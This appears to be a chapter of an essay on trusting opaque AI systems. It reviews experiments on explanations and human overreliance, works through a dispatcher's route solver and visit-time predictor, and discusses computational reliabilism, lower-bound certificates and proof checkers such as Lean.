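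## Exploring a learned model by questioning it

When the dispatcher drags customer F to another route, she sees the new total distance, which is a fact about the roads even if she distrusts the solver. She can experiment in a similar way with the network that predicts how long visits take. If she changes F's wiring from old to new, the prediction falls from 100 minutes to 50. But the 50 minutes is only another prediction by the same network, and if the network is wrong about F, it may be wrong about the altered F too.

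### What users can ask

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a study of loan decisions that put five common kinds of question into one program. The table applies the same questions to customer F, who has old wiring in a large home. It assumes the company books a long slot whenever the predicted time exceeds 70 minutes.

| Question | Method | Answer for customer F |
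|---|---|---|
| How does wiring affect predictions in general? | Partial dependence plot | 80 minutes on average with old wiring, 45 with new |
| Which features mattered most here? | SHAP | Wiring 35 minutes, size 25 |
| What is the smallest change that flips the result? | Counterfactual search | New wiring, or a small home |
| What if the wiring were new? | What-if query | 50 minutes, so a normal slot |
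| Which steps led to the result? | Decision tree | Old wiring, then large home, so a long slot |

To make a *partial dependence plot*, we give every past customer the same value for one feature, average the model's predictions, and repeat this for other values. The figures in the first row assume that half of the homes are large. They don't show that old wiring adds 20 minutes in a small home and 50 in a large one, which the dispatcher could discover with what-if queries.

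A dashboard usually has a tab for each question. In a conversational tool, the user picks questions from a menu or types them, and a language model can select the method to run and put the result into words. In both cases, all five answers describe the network. A dispatcher learns from them what the network would predict in other circumstances, but still has to decide whether to believe its prediction of how long F's visit will take.

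### Two measures of appropriate reliance

How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of whether they rely on it sensibly. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may agree with the advice only because she had already reached the same answer. In 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, participants therefore decided once on their own and again after seeing the advice.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases with a right initial answer and wrong advice in which she keeps her answer.

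Suppose the dispatcher decides for 20 jobs whether each needs a long slot, and then sees the network's recommendation.

| Her first answer | Advice | Jobs | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

Her RAIR is 4/5 = 0.8 and her RSR is 1/4 = 0.25. She judged 13 jobs correctly on her own and 14 with the advice. She would also have scored 14 by copying the network every time. If both measures had been 1, she would have judged 18 correctly.

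The two measures have to be read together, because a person who always follows the advice has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. Someone who switches at random in 70 per cent of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 0.7 and an RSR of about 0.3, and the two add up to about 1 however often a person switches at random. Only a sum above 1 suggests that a person can tell right advice from wrong. The dispatcher's sum is 1.05, which is hardly better than random.

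### The loan experiment

He and colleagues asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then with a model's prediction. They earned £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision.

The researchers chose the ten applicants so that the model was right on seven of them. In a pilot, 20 people without advice had been right about 60 per cent of the time, so the model's advice was worth considering but not following blindly. The model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes.

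One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with the five methods, and a third used the same methods through a scripted chatbot with buttons and menus. The fourth group's chatbot also compared the explanations with the three features each participant had named as most important. The fifth group could type anything to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the methods and described the results.

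| Group | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
| Chatbot with the user's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model agent | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less than the group without them. Only the group with the scripted chatbot switched to right advice significantly more often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70 per cent it would have reached by copying the model. People with the language model agent spent nearly three times as long as people with no explanations and were about as accurate.

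Accuracy could stay level while RSR fell sharply because the model was right more often than not. Following it more closely corrected some of the participants' mistakes and introduced about as many new ones. With a worse model, participants who followed it as closely would have made more mistakes.

RAIR and RSR add up to 0.92 in the group without explanations and to less in every other group, down to 0.59 with the agent. The exact values are not very informative because each participant saw only three wrong predictions, and those who had made the same mistake had no correct answer to keep. Participants also had to view at least two explanations for each applicant. But everyone made the first decision without help, so the large drop in RSR is hard to attribute to differences between the cases.

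*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations and 38 per cent of the time with them. The study did not detect a difference between the effect of explanations on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice.

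### Where the abstract goes further than the tests

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that the conversational interface led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their own tests barely support this. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that the conversational interface would do better than the dashboard on understanding, trust and appropriate reliance, and that bringing in the user's own reasons would further improve trust and reliance. They found no support for the hypotheses about understanding, reliance or the user's own reasons.

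They count the hypothesis about trust as partly supported, which is generous. Trust rose on one of three scales, the one that measures how understandable and predictable people find the system. The significant difference on that scale was between people who had explanations and people who did not. The hypothesis compared the conversation with the dashboard, and those two did not differ significantly.

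The researchers also claim in the abstract that the language model agent amplified overreliance. RSR was significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard, but they report no significant difference between the agent and the scripted chatbots. They also added the agent after registering the study and recruited its 61 users as a follow-up, so comparisons involving the agent are less secure than the others. Even so, every explanation tool in the study was associated with more overreliance.

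### The illusion of explanatory depth

According to He and colleagues, participants may have thought they understood the model better than they did. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. People tend to think they know how a zip works, then rate their understanding lower after trying to explain it step by step. A dispatcher who reads that old wiring contributed 35 minutes may likewise feel she knows why F's visit will be long, without knowing what the network learned about wiring or whether it is true.

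Participants who felt the explanations had improved their grasp of the important features were less likely to resist wrong advice (correlation −0.29) and no more accurate. The researchers also compared the features participants named as most important with the model's SHAP ranking. Participants who had used the language model agent matched it worst among the groups with explanations, and they had the lowest RSR.

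But participants whose choices matched the ranking well were also less likely to resist wrong advice, with a correlation of −0.30. If false understanding were the whole problem, people who really knew which features the model used should have been better at resisting it. Perhaps anyone who comes to see an applicant the way the model does will share its mistakes, whether or not they really understand the model. These participants were more accurate overall, as expected with a model that is usually right.

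Personality could also explain part of the pattern. People who tend to trust technology reported better understanding and resisted wrong advice less, and they might have done so without any explanations. To test the illusion directly, researchers would ask participants to write down how the model works, or to predict its answers for new applicants, and then check whether they became less sure of themselves. The loan experiment did not include this step, so the illusion remains a plausible guess about the cause.

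### Talking through an explanation

Two studies at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore used a different kind of task and found much better results for conversation. In the first, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical labels to five test pictures, so participants could tell them apart only by their explanations, which marked the parts of a picture that had influenced the label. For a picture of a Siamese cat, one explanation might mark the cat's head and body, and another might include the background.

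Half of the participants then discussed an explanation with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The other half spent 15 minutes reading the explanation alone, and everyone repeated the task. In the second study, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Conversational Explanations*) replaced the expert with a language model they had trained for such conversations. They compared it with the same model before this training and with reading, using 20 people per group.

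The table averages the results over the explanation methods in each study, two in 2023 and four in 2025.

| What participants did | Picked the best classifier: before | After | Trust in the explanation method (1 to 7): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: talked to an expert | 60% | 73% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 2023: read alone | 59% | 60% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 2025: talked to the trained model | 46% | 67% | 4.1 | 5.0 |
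| 2025: talked to the untrained model | 46% | 54% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 2025: read alone | 45% | 47% | 4.1 | 4.1 |

People clearly learned something from conversation that they did not learn from rereading. Many of their questions were about basics that a fixed explanation rarely covers, such as what a deep learning model is or what the colours in a picture mean.

However, the researchers had chosen pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. This is a fair way to test whether people can read an explanation, which was the aim. But because no poor classifier had a more convincing explanation than a good one, the studies cannot show whether conversation would help people spot a misleading explanation like those that persuaded the law students in the bail experiment.

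The trust questions were about the explanation method, and participants had no wrong advice to resist. Trust rose by nearly a full point among people who talked to the trained model, which is some reason for concern because three people who checked 30 of its answers judged about one in six factually wrong.

### Telling a classifier where to look

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that identifies a bird by comparing patches of its picture with patches of labelled photographs. Participants saw the classifier's label with five example photographs and the matching patches, and had to accept or reject the label. In the interactive version, they could also select which patches the classifier should use and see whether the label changed. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager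 when it compared only the body, but identified it correctly once a user added the beak.

The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions, about half of them on wrong labels. They judged 72.7 per cent of the labels correctly with the fixed explanation and 73.6 per cent with the interactive one, which is not a significant difference. They accepted about 40 per cent of the wrong labels with either explanation.

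Participants took a label's stability as a sign that it was right. They accepted right labels 91 per cent of the time when the label stayed the same after their changes, compared with 75 per cent when it changed. They rejected wrong labels only 53 per cent of the time when the label stayed the same, compared with 62 to 65 per cent when it changed.

This was reasonable. If participants changed every picture at least once, these percentages imply that about three quarters of the right labels stayed the same, but fewer than half of the wrong ones did. A label was therefore two or three times as likely to change if it was wrong. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a successful edit to a route, which favoured the medium solver over the good one by about 30 to 1. A shorter feasible route is also certain to be an improvement, whereas a new label for the bird might be wrong too.

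Nguyen and colleagues offer other reasons for the result. Most of the birds were large and near the center of the picture, so the classifier could usually find them without help, and its answers often stayed wrong even with guidance. Interaction might be more useful in cluttered scenes.

### A small study with a good model and a bad one

Unlike these experiments, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared trust in a good model with trust in a bad one, as the routing experiments did with solvers. Participants in a simulated loan game worked with two models, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Depending on their group, they had no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed account, or an interactive tool for asking what would have changed the decision.

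Average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 3.51 with the list, 3.87 with the detailed account and 4.22 with the interactive tool. But Sunny gives no separate averages for the two models, so the rise could reflect better calibration or more trust in both. It may be more trust in both, since Sunny reports in the discussion that participants were more willing to accept the worse model if they could follow or challenge its reasoning.

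The study had only 15 people in four groups, too few to settle the question. Its description is also inconsistent about the number of loan decisions, giving it as both 5 and 15. The study is best treated as an outline for a worthwhile experiment.

### Putting the evidence within reach

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as people invested in building it. A language model labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty percentage. Participants could also open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. In the windmill case, one document showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation. The original said that a well-placed windmill could take three years or less to generate as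 much energy as its construction used.

Each participant judged eight claims, and the model was right on half of them. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
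| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. Almost everyone read some evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on links to sources. In this study the documents opened beside the verdict, which probably encouraged people to open them.

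The study cannot establish that the evidence protected people from wrong verdicts, because every group had the evidence. The wrong verdicts may have been easy to doubt, and with only eight claims, a few obvious ones would affect the results. Participants could also choose "more research" without any penalty, whereas a real fact-checker has a deadline.

The certainty percentage influenced people's decisions even though it did not indicate whether the model was right. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones, yet people used 63 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of the others.

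People who used the evidence more tended to trust the system less. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one wrote. This suggests that distrust leads to checking at least as much as the reverse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents these results again but interprets the trust questionnaire as a measure of how much people feel they rely on the system. The trust figures also need some caution, because Warren and colleagues report that people with more trust followed the verdicts more overall but less within each of the three groups, and one of these results is probably a mistake.

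*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in ordinary chatbot use. Researchers recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with chatbots whose replies contained planted errors. People who repeated few of the errors tended to read the task carefully, check the reply and then work more independently, while those who repeated many kept going back to the chatbot's replies. This does not prove that working independently kept people from repeating errors, because careful people may be more likely both to work independently and to notice errors.

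### Testing an output or viewing more of the model

Changing a route helped people judge solvers, while questioning the loan model was associated with more overreliance. One possible explanation is that exploration helps people when it lets them test an output against something they can judge for themselves, but misleads them when it only shows them more explanations generated by the model.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations in general help a decision-maker only to the extent that they let her verify the prediction. It also argues that for most tasks, no explanation makes verification easy.

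The routing and loan experiments fit the hypothesis best. Routing participants could check a plan themselves, and anyone who found a shorter feasible one had shown that the solver's plan was not the shortest. Participants who raised an applicant's income and saw the prediction flip learned about the model but could not check whether the applicant would repay. More probing did not solve this problem. Users of the language model agent made more what-if queries and asked more often for the smallest change than users of the scripted chatbots, yet they had the lowest RSR of all. Some asked the agent whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy.

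The fact-checking study is compatible with the hypothesis, since people could compare each verdict with the documents, but it had no group without documents. The bird study fits only in part. Both versions included example photographs that people could judge, and the interactive version added only more of the classifier's output. This addition did not help people, but it did not mislead them either, since they accepted wrong labels about as often as before.

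The conversation studies fit the hypothesis worst. Participants got only a fuller account of how the explanations worked, yet they became better at picking the best classifier. A defender could reply that everyone knows what a cat looks like, so once people had learned to read the coloured areas, they could judge whether a classifier was relying on the part of the image that showed the cat. This may well be right, but a hypothesis that can so easily accommodate a result that seems to count against it needs a stricter test. The experiment with exam questions also fits poorly, because people who read a model's full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than people who saw only the answers.

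The routing and loan experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. The routing participants rated whole solvers of constant quality, while the loan participants had to spot individual mistakes by a model that was usually right, which may be harder with any tool. Also, one experiment measured trust, while the other's clearest result was about reliance.

No experiment here isolates the factor in the hypothesis. Researchers could isolate it by giving two groups of dispatchers the same network and the same controls for changing a customer's details. Each change would show one group the network's new prediction and the other group the recorded times of past visits to homes with those details. If the hypothesis is right, the group shown recorded times should have a higher RSR without a lower RAIR, and should trust a good network more than a poor one.

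Customer H, who has old wiring in a small flat, is an example of why the results might differ. With one of the two-weight models, the first group would see a predicted overrun of 21 minutes, while the second would see an empty list because the company has no record of a visit to such a home.

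## Grounds for trust that do not require retracing

The dispatcher cannot read through ten million candidate plans or make sense of 11,301 weights. A sceptic might say that she therefore has no business trusting the solver or the network. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Trust in an output needs a justification.
- Having a justification requires a survey of the steps that produced the output.
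- Nobody can survey the steps of a large computation.
- So trust in the output of a large computation is unjustified.

Durán and Formanek discuss this argument for computer simulations and compare it with an older puzzle about mathematics. Nobody can inspect every whole number, yet mathematicians prove theorems about all of them. One method is induction, in which they prove a claim for the number 1 and then prove that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. These two short proofs cover infinitely many cases. A sceptic can still ask what justifies induction, but few people conclude that arithmetic is unjustified.

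The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The premise that trust needs a justification is hard to deny, because if it were false, trusting a random plan would be as sensible as trusting a good one. Critics have attacked the other two premises.

### Whether well-built software is opaque

Julian Newman argues that people can follow the steps of well-engineered software, and that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, he writes that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque". A well-built solver, for example, might have separate modules for measuring distances, checking time windows and proposing moves. A programmer who has tested the distance module can treat its result as a single step.

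Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates opacity. Programmers hide the inside of a module from the people who use it, so someone who writes the search loop may not know how the distance module rounds its numbers. They also cite John Symons and Jack Horner, who argue that nobody could test every path through a program in a lifetime. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has more than a billion billion paths.

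Newman seems right about programs, since tidy modules help a programmer understand simulated annealing and find bugs in it. But Newman seems wrong about individual runs, because tidy modules don't reduce the number of accepted and rejected moves in a run. They help even less with the network that predicts visit times, whose code is already simple and whose learning is stored in its weights.

### Reliability instead of a survey

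Durán and Formanek, who are reliabilists, deny that justification requires surveying the steps. Reliabilists hold that any adequate account of justification or knowledge must mention the reliability of the process behind a belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her without knowing anything about retinas. In Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), Lance Fortnow similarly asks whether people board a plane because they understand the physics or because air travel has a strong safety record.

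*Computational reliabilism* applies this idea to algorithms. In Durán's (2025) version, set out in *Beyond transparency*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time. This is a tendency, not just a past record, so five lucky days do not make a solver reliable, and a new solver can be reliable before anyone has used it. Durán counts an output as true if it is adequate for the purpose at hand. A route plan is neither true nor false, so the dispatcher would have to believe something like "this plan is at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest one".

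Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, Durán lists three types of *reliability indicator*.

*Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, testing, and how well an algorithm performs on new data. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested it enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to catch software faults.

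*Computer-based scientific practice* is about whether the algorithm uses accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers, used a graph linking diseases, genes and drugs to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Durán imagines a twin system that identifies the same drug from patterns in data alone. Researchers would have much less reason to believe the twin's suggestion, at least until clinical trials had confirmed it.

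*Social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and acceptance by the people concerned. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other doctors warned that the drug could leave patients with weak immune systems vulnerable to other viruses. The developers accepted this limit on where their system was reliable.

The dispatcher can look for all three indicators without retracing a run. She can ask how the solver did on standard test problems, whether it uses realistic driving times, and whether anyone changes it when electricians complain. The theory helps less when the answers conflict. Durán admits he has no general rule for weighing the indicators against one another, so two careful people with the same evidence could disagree about whether the solver is reliable.

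### A network that sorted faces

Durán tests the theory on a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort people into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954.

An AUC of 0.954 means that the network has a 95.4 per cent chance of giving a random photo from the criminal group a higher score than a random photo from the other group. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy also depends on the cut-off and on who is photographed. With this AUC, the network could, at one cut-off, flag 88 per cent of the criminal group and 12 per cent of everyone else. The table applies these rates to the photos and to an imaginary town where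 one person in a hundred has a criminal record.

| People | Flagged, with a record | Flagged, without a record | Share of flagged people with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photos (about 730 with a record, 1,120 without) | 642 | 134 | 83% |
| The town (1,000 with a record, 99,000 without) | 880 | 11,880 | 7% |

As a precaution, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance. This is evidence that the two groups of photos differed, but not that the faces did. If the photos of convicted people had come from a different source, the network could have learned to recognise the source, and shuffling the labels would still have reduced its accuracy to about chance.

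Durán himself objects that accuracy is the only thing in the network's favour. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and the network includes no theory of any of these. He adds that looking inside the network would not help Wu and Zhang. They could show that it responded to the curve of people's mouths, but this would only explain how it sorted the photos, not give anyone a reason to think that mouths reveal criminals.

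Durán's verdict on the network is surely right, but his definition does not quite support it. If the network turned out to be right about most people in the town, it would produce true outputs most of the time, with or without a theory of crime. He would probably answer that an algorithm must also have the right indicators behind it. That condition would be hard for the electricians' network to meet, since it includes no theory of wiring either. He does allow for such systems, provided that the relevant experts later assess their outputs against what they know. This is easy for visit times, because experts can check each prediction once the job is finished.

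Looking inside a system may also be more useful than Durán allows. It would help a great deal to know whether the network responded to faces or to photographic style. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could argue along these lines. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) identifies three major challenges to the theory: the indispensability of a system's internal features, how warrant passes from the indicators to results, and the opacity of errors.

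### Which cases a success rate covers

Suppose the vendor runs an exact solver overnight to find the shortest plan for each of the past 200 days, and counts the stochastic solver's plan as good if it was at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest. Today is a Monday with fifteen customers.

| Days | Good plans | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Days with more than 12 customers | 33 of 50 | 66% |
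| Mondays with more than 12 customers | 9 of 10 | 90% |

Today belongs to all three classes, so the solver's reliability today is unclear. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it in medicine back to 1866 and notes that valid methods can give very different risk estimates for the same patient. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that people who read an individual's probability off a well-calibrated risk score assume a solution to this problem that they do not have.

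The narrowest class is not always the best choice, because it may contain too few cases. Nine successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56 per cent to nearly 100, so the dispatcher can learn little from the Mondays.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method that is calibrated on the cases they care about. The dispatcher needs the 90 per cent figure to estimate fuel costs for the year, and the 66 per cent figure to decide whether to let the solver run for another hour on a busy day.

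Records can refute a claim about reliability even if they cannot establish the rate for a single day. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that a model must be wrong if its average prediction for a large class does not match the actual outcomes. If a vendor promises 90 per cent good plans on every kind of day, about 45 of the 50 busy days should have had good plans. Only 33 did, which is far too few to blame on chance.

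These replies seem good enough for the dispatcher, who needs a sensible policy more than the single correct probability for today. They are less satisfying when two advisers disagree about a single case. Some defenders of computational reliabilism suggest that when a doctor and an AI system disagree, the more reliable one should prevail. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that which one is more reliable can depend on the level at which they are compared. For instance, the system may do better across all patients, while this doctor does better with patients like the one being treated.

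### When conditions change

A record of past performance is also little evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the record does not cover. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) warns that a system is often less reliable in use than its accuracy on carefully prepared test data suggests. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors thought best.

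Doboszewski and Elder describe a starker case from cosmology. Researchers trained a model on simulated universes, and it could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within about 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. But a model trained on one family of simulations failed on another, and it was too opaque for anyone to establish why.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) argues that reliability is conditional. A face recognition system that works well on bare faces may fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone adapts the system, much as people stop relying on their eyes in fog, but they need not conclude that the system was never reliable.

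This is sensible as long as somebody notices the change, but many changes are less obvious than masks or fog. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and one velocity value became too large for the 16 bits the software reserved for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

Doboszewski and Elder therefore set conditions for relying on opaque methods. Developers should train them on a wide range of possibilities, keep track of the biases they may introduce, and try them first on questions that other methods have already answered. The electricians' company can do something similar by comparing predicted and actual visit times every week. If the company starts to install heat pumps, the prediction errors will grow and it will find out within days. The comparison is also worth repeating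 after every update, because the earlier results came from the old version.

### Rare errors and the people they affect

Paul Humphreys, who introduced the standard definition of opacity, raised another objection in 2020. A face recognition system might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place one innocent person at a crime scene. The error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks a serious enough error can still undermine the system's status as a source of knowledge.

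Durán's reply depends on what caused the error. If it was a random fault, running the system again will probably not reproduce it, and people can still regard the system as reliable. If the error recurs, something is systematically wrong, and they should look for the indicator that misled them. That indicator may be valid only under certain conditions, as with the masks, or may be the wrong one, as with the accuracy of Wu and Zhang's network.

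An indicator may also be missing. Durán's example is NarxCare, which alerts doctors to possible drug misuse. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had thought to check for this. Durán recommends that doctors look into such critical cases themselves, but not into every output, because checking them all would defeat the purpose of the system.

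This may be enough to preserve a doctor's confidence in NarxCare, but it does not resolve Kathryn's complaint. If the system is right about 999 patients in 1,000, her doctor has good reason to take the warning seriously, but that accuracy does not tell Kathryn what went wrong or help her to correct it. Giorgia Pozzi, whose work on the case Durán cites, treats it as an example of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by giving their word too little weight.

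A reliabilist can reply that the theory concerns when a belief is justified, and that what people owe Kathryn is a separate question. This is true, but it means that reliability alone cannot settle whether a clinic should use the system. It also does not follow that the clinic owes her a full retracing. She needs the list of prescriptions behind the score and someone with the authority to remove the ones for her pets, rather than a diagram of the algorithm, which would not help her.

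The same goes for a suspect identified by a face match. Durán notes that forensic experts can usually compare the match with other evidence, especially DNA. If the match is the only evidence, a low error rate is a poor answer to a suspect who says she was elsewhere.

### A bound on how bad one plan can be

A record is evidence about the dispatcher's solver in general, but sometimes she can also judge today's plan itself. A *lower bound* is a distance that no feasible plan can beat. If today's plan is 104 kilometres long and someone has proved a lower bound of 100, today's plan is at most 4 per cent longer than the shortest feasible plan. This holds regardless of how the solver found the plan, even if it was by luck.

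One can get a bound by solving an easier version of the problem. Suppose one electrician has to visit A, B and C and return to the depot. Any round trip uses two roads at every stop, and together they are at least as long as the two shortest roads that meet there.

| Stop | Two shortest roads | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 km and 12 km | 22 km |
| A | 6 km and 10 km | 16 km |
| B | 6 km and 12 km | 18 km |
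| C | 14 km and 16 km | 30 km |

The sums add up to 86 kilometres. This counts every road of a trip twice, once at each end, so no trip can be shorter than 43 kilometres.

The table is a simple *certificate*, which is evidence that comes with an output and lets someone check a stated property of that output. The dispatcher can verify the table with a map and a pencil.

The bound is also rather weak. The only other road, from the depot to C, is 22 kilometres long. The shortest trip (depot, A, C, B, depot) is 52 kilometres, but the bound shows only that it is at most 21 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A large gap between a plan's length and the bound can therefore mean that the plan is bad or that the bound is weak. Exact solvers compute much tighter bounds, though these usually take more work to check. Every bound also depends on the data, so if the map is wrong about a road, the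 guarantee may not hold.

### What 59 runs can show

If nobody can supply a useful bound, the dispatcher can run a stochastic solver many times and keep the best plan. One run has a 0.95 chance of missing the best 5 per cent of the results this solver tends to produce for these customers, so the chance that 59 independent runs all miss is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. The best of the 59 plans is therefore in that top 5 per cent with a probability of just over 95 per cent. She would need 299 runs to reach the top 1 per cent with the same probability.

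She can also use this to decide when to stop. Ignoring ties, each of 60 runs is equally likely to be the best, so a sixtieth run has only a 1 in 60 chance of beating the first 59.

But the calculation compares each plan only with other plans from the same solver. A solver that always gets stuck at plans 30 per cent longer than the optimum will produce 59 such plans, and the best will still be in its top 5 per cent. The dispatcher learns that more runs of this solver are unlikely to help much. To learn whether a different solver would do better, she needs a lower bound on the optimal plan's length, or she needs to run the other solver.

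Neither method works for the prediction that F's visit will take 100 minutes, because the company's data can't establish how long the visit will take. Before the electrician arrives, the network's track record is the best evidence available.

### The four-colour theorem and proof checkers

Mathematicians had expected a proof to be something they could go through and see to be correct. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem could not be surveyed in this way. He concluded that if mathematicians accepted the theorem because a computer had done part of the work, they were relying on something like an experiment, and mathematics had become partly empirical.

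Paul Teller replied a year later that surveying is how people check whether they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. This seems right, and it also undermines the sceptical argument, because if surveying is one way of checking, there may be others.

One alternative is a *proof checker*, such as the program Lean. Someone writes the proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small core program, the kernel, tests each step. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that another checker, Coq, accepted in full, including the part that had troubled Tymoczko. The proof was still unsurveyable, but instead of trusting a program written for this one theorem, mathematicians now had to trust only Coq's kernel, a short, general program that experts can read and many other people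 have used.

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter than human readers. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a standard proof that relies on nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ being less than 1, where n is the length of the input and k is fixed. This is true for long inputs, but for k = 4 and n = 10 the value is about 9.8. People dismiss the short inputs, but Lean requires a separate argument for them. It also requires a proof that a computer can do certain simple operations quickly, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention.

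If the kernel works correctly and the author has not added axioms, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the checker's axioms. As with the sudoku, it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. A language model that gets 999 proofs wrong and one right can still supply a theorem, so the objections about success rates don't apply.

A checked proof does not guarantee that its statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose a vendor delivers a checked proof that every feasible plan is at least 100 kilometres long, but someone has entered a time window for customer C that ends before it begins. The statement is then true simply because no plan is feasible, and the checker would also accept a proof that every feasible plan is at least a million kilometres long. Somebody has to read the statement and its definitions and confirm that they describe the real problem.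 These are usually much shorter than the proof.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, shows how this works for an important result. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. According to Fortnow's post on the refutation in Computational Complexity, the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × log log n/√(log n). This exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero, so for every c greater than zero, the exponent is below cn when n is large enough.

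With the paper, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation that an internal Claude model had discovered. That refutation also has a Lean proof. According to a label on that paper's web page, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof himself when he wrote that it was safe to consider the hypothesis dead.

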